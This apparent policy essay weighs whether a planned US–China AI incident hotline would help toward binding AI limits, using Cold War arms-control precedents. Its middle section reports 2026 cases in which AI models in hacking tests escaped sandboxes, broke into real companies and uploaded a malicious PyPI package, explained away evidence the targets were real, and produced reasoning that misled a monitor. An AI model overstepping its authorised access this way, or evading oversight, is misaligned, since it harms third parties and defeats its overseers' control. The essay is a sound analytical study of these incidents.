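The influence ran partly from arms talks to hotlines, since the strategic arms talks produced the 1971 hotline upgrade. The talks had begun in November 1969, and technical groups working under the two arms control delegations drafted both the upgrade and the accident agreement. The governments signed those on 30 September 1971 and the first limits on missiles and missile defenses the following May. But the case does count against the idea that leaders stop after an easy success, because Nixon and Brezhnev had two easy successes and still signed the hard agreement.

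The United States and China have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 but have not signed an arms control treaty with each other since. India and Pakistan have had an army hotline since their 1971 war but have no treaty limiting their weapons. Skeptics can't easily blame the hotlines, because they would need to name a treaty that either pair came close to signing. China has long had simpler reasons to refuse such a treaty. Its arsenal was far smaller than America's, and McGuire says its military strategists see arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. But these cases also weaken the claim that hotlines lead to arms limits.

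### When later agreements reused earlier ones

To judge whether a hotline prepared the way for a larger agreement, it is more informative to ask whether the larger agreement used anything from the hotline agreement than to ask which came first. Improved relations or a frightening crisis can produce both, the smaller one quickly and the larger one slowly, so their order can't settle the question.

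In Europe, agreements to announce military exercises prepared the way for a binding arms treaty, with each step extending something officials already knew how to do. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which was not a treaty, governments agreed to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops three weeks ahead. In Stockholm in 1986, the same governments lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to six weeks, and accepted inspections that they could not refuse. In 1990, the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty limiting their tanks, artillery and aircraft, with much more intrusive inspections.

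This is probably the best precedent for an AI channel that starts with notification. But it took fifteen years, and the voluntary version had not led to anything stronger in the first ten, before Gorbachev came to power. Without a Soviet leader who wanted to cut his army, it might have stayed voluntary.

A binding agreement followed more quickly after the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create the centers in September 1987, and that December they signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. The treaty required many notifications, which the two governments sent through the centers. Negotiations had begun six years earlier, so the centers didn't bring about the treaty, but they saved the governments from having to build a notification system for it.

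The short history of US–China AI talks can be read as support for either view. The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* presents the agreement as a product of the earlier talks and expresses hope for more. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls it the most significant advance in a process with modest results. However, neither government had to give anything up. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the two sides negotiated when and how to announce the policy, while each had its own reasons for following it. The talks lapsed when Trump took office.

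### Experiments on small measures and large ones

The closest research on crowding out concerns climate policy. *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein, reports six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. The researchers asked participants whether they would support a carbon tax, and also offered some of them a "nudge" that signs households up for green electricity unless they opt out. Support for the tax was lower when the nudge was available. Hagmann and his colleagues think the nudge gave people false hope of a painless solution. Telling participants how little the nudge would achieve helped to remove the effect, and they still supported the nudge.

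Seth Werfel (2017) found something similar in survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan. He asked a random group to report what they had done to save energy after the Fukushima disaster, and those people were then less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. The effect was larger for people who had done more.

These results make it plausible that news of a hotline could reduce public support for limits on AI, especially if officials describe it as a guardrail. They also suggest that officials could easily counter this effect by saying plainly that the hotline does not prevent accidents. The results are much weaker evidence about governments, because nobody in the experiments was negotiating with a rival, and a president can reject a treaty that the public still supports. Researchers could easily test the effect on public support directly by telling half of a survey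 sample about the September agreement and asking everyone about a binding limit.

Political scientists have studied the move from weak to strong agreements mostly through case studies. The usual example of success is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which required almost nothing and was followed two years later by binding cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. But British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in the same year as the convention, so this is another case of a small agreement followed by a scare. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) argued that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. This applies well to notification, so Washington would learn very little from years of punctual incident reports about whether Beijing would obey a limit on its best models.

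### What the talks should aim at

The current American debate is mostly about the purpose of the talks. Lonergan, who judges the channel as a confidence-building measure, quotes Bessent as saying the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency". By that standard, the channel can succeed even if it never leads to a treaty.

McGuire wants limits eventually. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as wanting the dialogue to aim at constraints on both countries, and object that this treats the dialogue as arms control. But in his own essay, written before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, he says Trump should not seek an agreement yet and should try "to create the conditions for such an agreement down the road". He proposes narrow talks on safety alongside much tighter export controls. He estimates that China is eight months behind and that better controls could widen the gap to eighteen or twenty-four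 months. He argues that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would fear getting caught if it cheated.

McGuire accepts that talks could build relationships and lay a foundation, but he thinks only pressure will change Beijing's mind. Pressure might change it in the wrong direction, because by his own account China's leaders care most about falling further behind, and a government in that position may put everything into catching up. Beijing has also cancelled talks over smaller provocations than the ones he recommends, so talks and pressure may not coexist for long. His claim that nobody could verify a limit today is more convincing, though he expects superior American models to help with verification later.

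MacCarthy and Schonander reject negotiation altogether. They want the parties to exchange best practices and perhaps promise to contact each other between meetings if something urgent happens. They say that red lines and restrictions on releasing models might come "eventually", after trust has grown, but also that the parties shouldn't aim even at shared norms. The two statements are compatible if the parties can hope for limits without planning for them.

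Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, takes a position somewhere in between. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying that the dialogue could become a "crisis management mechanism" in which the governments define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and stolen models. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too much to expect for now. But red lines would give the governments something to cite when they complain, as the rules did in the naval talks with Moscow.

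Matt Sheehan, whose idea of working in parallel MacCarthy and Schonander adopt, gives the best reason not to worry that hotlines will replace binding agreements. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he argues that each country will make the most important decisions internally, out of self-interest, and he treats binding agreements as a bonus. If he is right, domestic regulation is what needs protecting, and a hotline to Beijing is unlikely to become an excuse for dropping it. He would walk away from talks if Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety work for looser chip controls, because he doubts that anyone does such work well as a concession.

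All three positions keep chip controls out of the safety talks. This guards against a government demanding concessions on chips in return for taking part, but it also rules out the exchange of concessions that usually produces a binding treaty. If the two governments ever want such a treaty, they will have to change the rules of the dialogue or bargain somewhere else.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that binding rules will probably become possible only after a crisis, as international nuclear safety rules did after Chernobyl. They recommend preparing for that crisis with both draft treaty texts and back-channels like the Cold War "red phones", because governments respond better to a crisis when they can use institutions that already exist.

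### Whether limits would need a channel anyway

Any limit on AI would raise questions about compliance. If American satellites spotted an unexpected data center in Inner Mongolia, American officials would want to ask about it before accusing anyone, and Chinese officials would have questions about American laboratories.

The 1972 arms agreements had a body to handle questions about compliance, the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private at least twice a year. The Soviets complained that shelters over American missile silos hid them from satellites, and the Americans made the shelters smaller. The Americans asked why a Soviet air defense radar was tracking ballistic missiles during tests, and the tracking soon stopped. The commission worked less well on a deliberate violation. In 1983 the Americans discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where one of the agreements forbade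 it. The Soviets insisted it was for tracking objects in space and did not admit the violation until 1989.

The reply is correct that limits need a channel, but the channel doesn't have to come first. Washington and Moscow set up the commission seven months after they signed the limits. A duty officer who handles incident forms would also be the wrong person to argue about a radar. The case for starting early is stronger with AI because there is less time to settle disputes. The six-year argument over the Krasnoyarsk radar did little damage, since one radar could not defend the country, but a government eight months behind in AI could overtake its rival while the two sides were still discussing whether it had cheated.

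## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about the use of a hotline

Questions about compliance will arise only if states reach an agreement, but AI incidents are already happening. In the months before the United States and China agreed on a channel, several AI companies admitted that their models had broken into other companies' computers during safety tests, and CNN reported that a false AI-written report had nearly led American troops to board a Chinese ship. No government is publicly known to have called another about any of these incidents. Whether a hotline could have helped in each case depends on whether anyone could have called in time and what they could have said.

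### Break-ins that nobody noticed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Two days later Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, began searching its own records. By the next day it had found three similar incidents among 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

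In these tests Claude had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry that programmers use to install Python software, and 15 real systems ran it.

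In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, and the July search had missed the break-in.

Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, describes a very similar case involving Google. In May, Gemini models that Irregular was testing got onto the open web and broke into three companies' servers, reportedly without taking anything. Google confirmed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. By then, Google was one of the few big developers that had not disclosed a lapse of this kind, according to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Meta had confirmed an intrusion in August, CNN reported.

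The dates make it hard to use these cases to argue for a fast line. Anthropic did not know about the January break-in for about seven months, or about the earliest of the other three incidents, from April, for about three months. When it contacted the three organizations on 27 July, the two it could reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic's July report does not name the organizations or their countries. If one had been a Chinese port operator, Washington would have had nothing to report, and Beijing nothing to ask about, until late July.

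A hotline saves minutes or hours, so it could not have made up for those months. Better monitoring could have, since Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block a model in the middle of a task, reliably catch this behavior. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so somebody watching would have had time to step in. But a developer that notices at once can usually stop the model without help from Beijing. A call can prevent harm only when the developer knows about the problem and can't fix it alone, for example because copies of the model are running on other people's machines.

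The PyPI package comes closest to that, since switching Claude off would not have removed it. It was online for about an hour before PyPI's own security system deleted it. If Anthropic had noticed the upload immediately and Washington had warned Beijing at the speed of the Moscow–Washington hotline in 1967, the translated warning would have taken 17 minutes to arrive. That would have left about 43 minutes for Anthropic to convince an American agency that the matter was serious and for Beijing to find whoever was installing the package, so emailing PyPI would have been much quicker.

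### When Washington doesn't know either

If a Chinese company had caught the intruder, it would have seen stolen passwords and a disposable email address, which look like ordinary crime, and some signs that an AI system was at work. Had Chinese officials asked in May whether the system was American, an honest American official would have said that he knew of nothing like that, and he could easily have been wrong.

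Suppose Beijing initially sees a 50 percent chance that an American AI system is responsible for an intrusion. American officials always admit what they know, but they hear about their companies' accidents within a day only one time in ten. Out of 100 such intrusions, American systems cause 50, and Washington admits to 5. It denies knowledge of the other 45 and of the 50 that aren't American. After a denial, the chance that the system is American is 45 in 95, or 47 percent, so the call barely changes Beijing's estimate.

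If Washington heard about nine accidents in ten, the same denial would lower the chance to 5 in 55, or 9 percent. The officials are equally honest in both cases. In 2026, a guilty government would more likely have been unaware of the accident than lying about it, which is what skeptics usually worry about. That ignorance would have made the hotline almost as uninformative as lying would.

The denial could also do harm later, when the company published the truth. Beijing would then have a false written statement from Washington, and few people there would believe that Washington hadn't known. Washington could more safely reply that it knows of nothing so far, is asking the companies, and will write again by a stated time. To give a more useful answer, it would need companies to report their accidents to it quickly. Anthropic's July report mentions telling Irregular, the three organizations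 and the PyPI team, but no government agency, though the company may have told one privately.

### What the sender could have said

Even a developer that searches its own records learns the facts in stages. Anthropic's two reports show roughly what it could have told a foreign government, and when:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic could have reported |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Claude may have reached the internet during tests, and all cyber tests have stopped |
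| 24 July | There were three incidents |
| August | There was a fourth, in January |
| September | The July explanation relied too much on the models' stated beliefs |
| Still unknown in September | A single root cause of Mythos 5's behavior |

In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misbehavior by the models, which had apparently believed that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. Six weeks later it took the harsher view that Claude tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and was reckless in pursuing its task. Researchers reached that view by rerunning the models from various points in the transcripts, changing the evidence they saw, and examining their internal activity, none of which a foreign ministry will have done in the first hour of an incident.

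The logs were misleading. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. But when researchers edited the transcript to make this less plausible, it mostly kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence that it was not in a simulation was unambiguous. Anthropic also tried a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact. The monitor would have missed this incident because it concluded from the reasoning that no real harm was being done. One argument for a hotline is that a government can support a claim of accident by sending logs. This incident weakens that argument, because the logs were authentic and still misled the company that owned them about the cause.

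In the first hours, a rival mostly needs to know whether a government ordered the attack and whether it is still going on. Anthropic could have answered the second question on the day it started looking. But it took weeks to revise its account of the cause, which is a good reason to leave causes to the later joint reviews that Godek and Elmgren propose.

The question about orders can have an awkward answer, because the testers had told Claude to attack something. A British case is even more awkward. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and was running it without the usual cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If the model had hit a Chinese ministry,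 London would have had to explain that a government body was testing an AI's hacking abilities on the open internet and that the AI had gone further than it was allowed to, which would have been true but sounds like a cover story.

But this was the only break-in where a government was running the test, so it didn't depend on a company to tell it. Britain could have called whoever was affected much sooner than Washington could have about the January incident.

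### Where a message would have helped

A late warning still has some value, because stolen passwords work until somebody changes them. Three days after first trying, Anthropic had still not reached one of the three organizations, though it had notified all of them by September. If a victim in another country ignores emails from an unfamiliar American company, a hotline could carry the warning to the victim's government, which probably knows whom to phone. This is a modest use for a hotline, and it doesn't require anyone to answer within minutes.

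The better argument is that one developer's disclosure can help others find incidents they have missed. Anthropic had overlooked its own incidents since at least April, then found three of them within three days of reading OpenAI's disclosure. Chinese developers might also find some if they knew what to look for. None of the disclosures above came from a Chinese company, which could mean that Chinese models have behaved better, that their developers have kept quiet, or that nobody has searched.

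A skeptic can reply that OpenAI did all this by publishing, where anyone in Beijing could read it, and for most incidents that is enough. A private channel adds something when the details would help criminals, as they would if OpenAI's models had used a flaw nobody had fixed yet. Some useful sharing also has to happen between companies. The same contractor, Irregular, built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents and ran the one in which Gemini escaped. If Anthropic had spotted the January break-in when it happened and warned Irregular, the later ones might not have happened.

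None of these break-ins would clearly have qualified for the channel that Elmgren and Koh describe, which is for events that need an urgent, large-scale response. A few hundred rows of data and 15 infected systems don't seem to meet that standard. So states would probably not have used the channel even if it worked exactly as intended, and that would not have shown whether it would be valuable in a disaster.

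There is a case for a lower reporting threshold. There were eight known break-ins, counting Anthropic's four incidents and one each from OpenAI, Google, Meta and the British institute. If the United States had reported all eight, China would have received about one message a month over the first eight months of the year. Officials could easily handle that many, and they would get practice with real reports instead of invented ones. The reports would also give away few secrets where companies publish anyway. Anthropic has put the transcript of the PyPI attack online, which reveals far more than a notification form would.

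### The Chinese cargo ship

The incident that came closest to a fight between the United States and China involved a false intelligence report, not hacking. The report, which circulated in the US military in the spring of 2026 during the war with Iran, claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

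Schuler (2026) recounts in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which one of CNN's sources said "almost started a war". Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called the operation off.

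The story rests on four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment, and that CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying. If the account is accurate, it is the kind of near miss that people have in mind when they propose an AI hotline.

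But it is hard to see who would have used a hotline before the boarding. The officers planning it didn't know that an AI system had failed. They had what looked like an ordinary report, and the familiar format made it more convincing. They could have asked Beijing about the cargo, but Beijing would have denied smuggling nuclear parts whether or not it was doing so, and the question would have warned any smugglers. As with Able Archer in 1983, a hotline is no use until somebody suspects a misunderstanding. By the time the officials suspected one, they could cancel the operation themselves.

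Someone saved the situation by checking the source. CNN found that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Washington could, on its own, require a second analyst to read the original intelligence before anyone launches an operation based on an AI-written report. That rule would have helped more here than any agreement with China.

A hotline would have mattered more if the boarding had gone ahead. Beijing would have wanted to know quickly whether the Americans were about to stop other Chinese ships. The true explanation, that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, would have been very hard to prove without handing over secret intelligence about Chinese shipping, and Chinese leaders had not believed that the 1999 US bombing of their embassy in Belgrade was a mistake. A promise to release the ship and its crew by a certain hour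 would have been easier to believe, because Beijing could have checked whether the Americans kept it.

This case supports a crisis line, but mainly a military one, which the two defense ministries already have. A civilian office for AI incidents might have learned about the boarding from the news.

The Chinese response was surprisingly mild. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who treated the episode as a reason to cooperate on AI safety. Shen Yi of Fudan University warned about militaries that put speed ahead of verification. This is slightly encouraging for anyone who hopes governments will admit their near misses, since South Africa was treated much worse for reporting Omicron. But the article came out on 20 September, three days before Xi began a state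 visit to Washington, when Beijing had good reason to avoid a quarrel. Washington also hadn't volunteered anything, and the public found out months later because people talked to CNN.

### The channel since the September summit

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that the AI dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to the ChinaTechNews article *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The article also reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

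Trump sounded more willing after he met Xi in Shenzhen later that month. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that he said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI under human control. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. That rule would not have prevented the cargo ship scare, because humans made every decision, relying on a bad report.

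These reports from Shenzhen give few details about the incident channel. On 17 November, just before the meeting, EconoTimes could find no public threshold for an alert. As far as was publicly known, the offices at each end were still unnamed, so neither government had anywhere to send a test message.

It would be unfair to read much into the delay so far. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline 71 days after signing the agreement in 1963, and by 17 November only 53 days had passed since the White House published its fact sheet. The US–China leaders' line took about six months to go from a summit promise to an announcement by the foreign ministers. But those lines needed equipment, and an AI incident channel could start with two email addresses and a list of names. The choice of agencies and thresholds is more likely to be holding it up, and that can take much longer than an engineering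 job.

Defining which incidents each state should report will be harder than it looks. According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving *its* models. In the British case, the model was American but the tester was not. Schuler notes that Anthropic said in September it had stopped an actor linked to Iran from using Claude to track US naval forces and look for weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals. If the targets had been Chinese warships, a warning that the system was American would have been correct but dangerously misleading. The form would need separate boxes for who built the model, who was running it and who gave it the task, and each would have to allow "unknown" as an answer.

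Once the two governments have named their offices, the PyPI incident would make a good first exercise. The transcript is already public, so neither side would have to reveal secrets. American officials could send the warning as if the upload had just happened and see whether it reached a Chinese security team within the hour.
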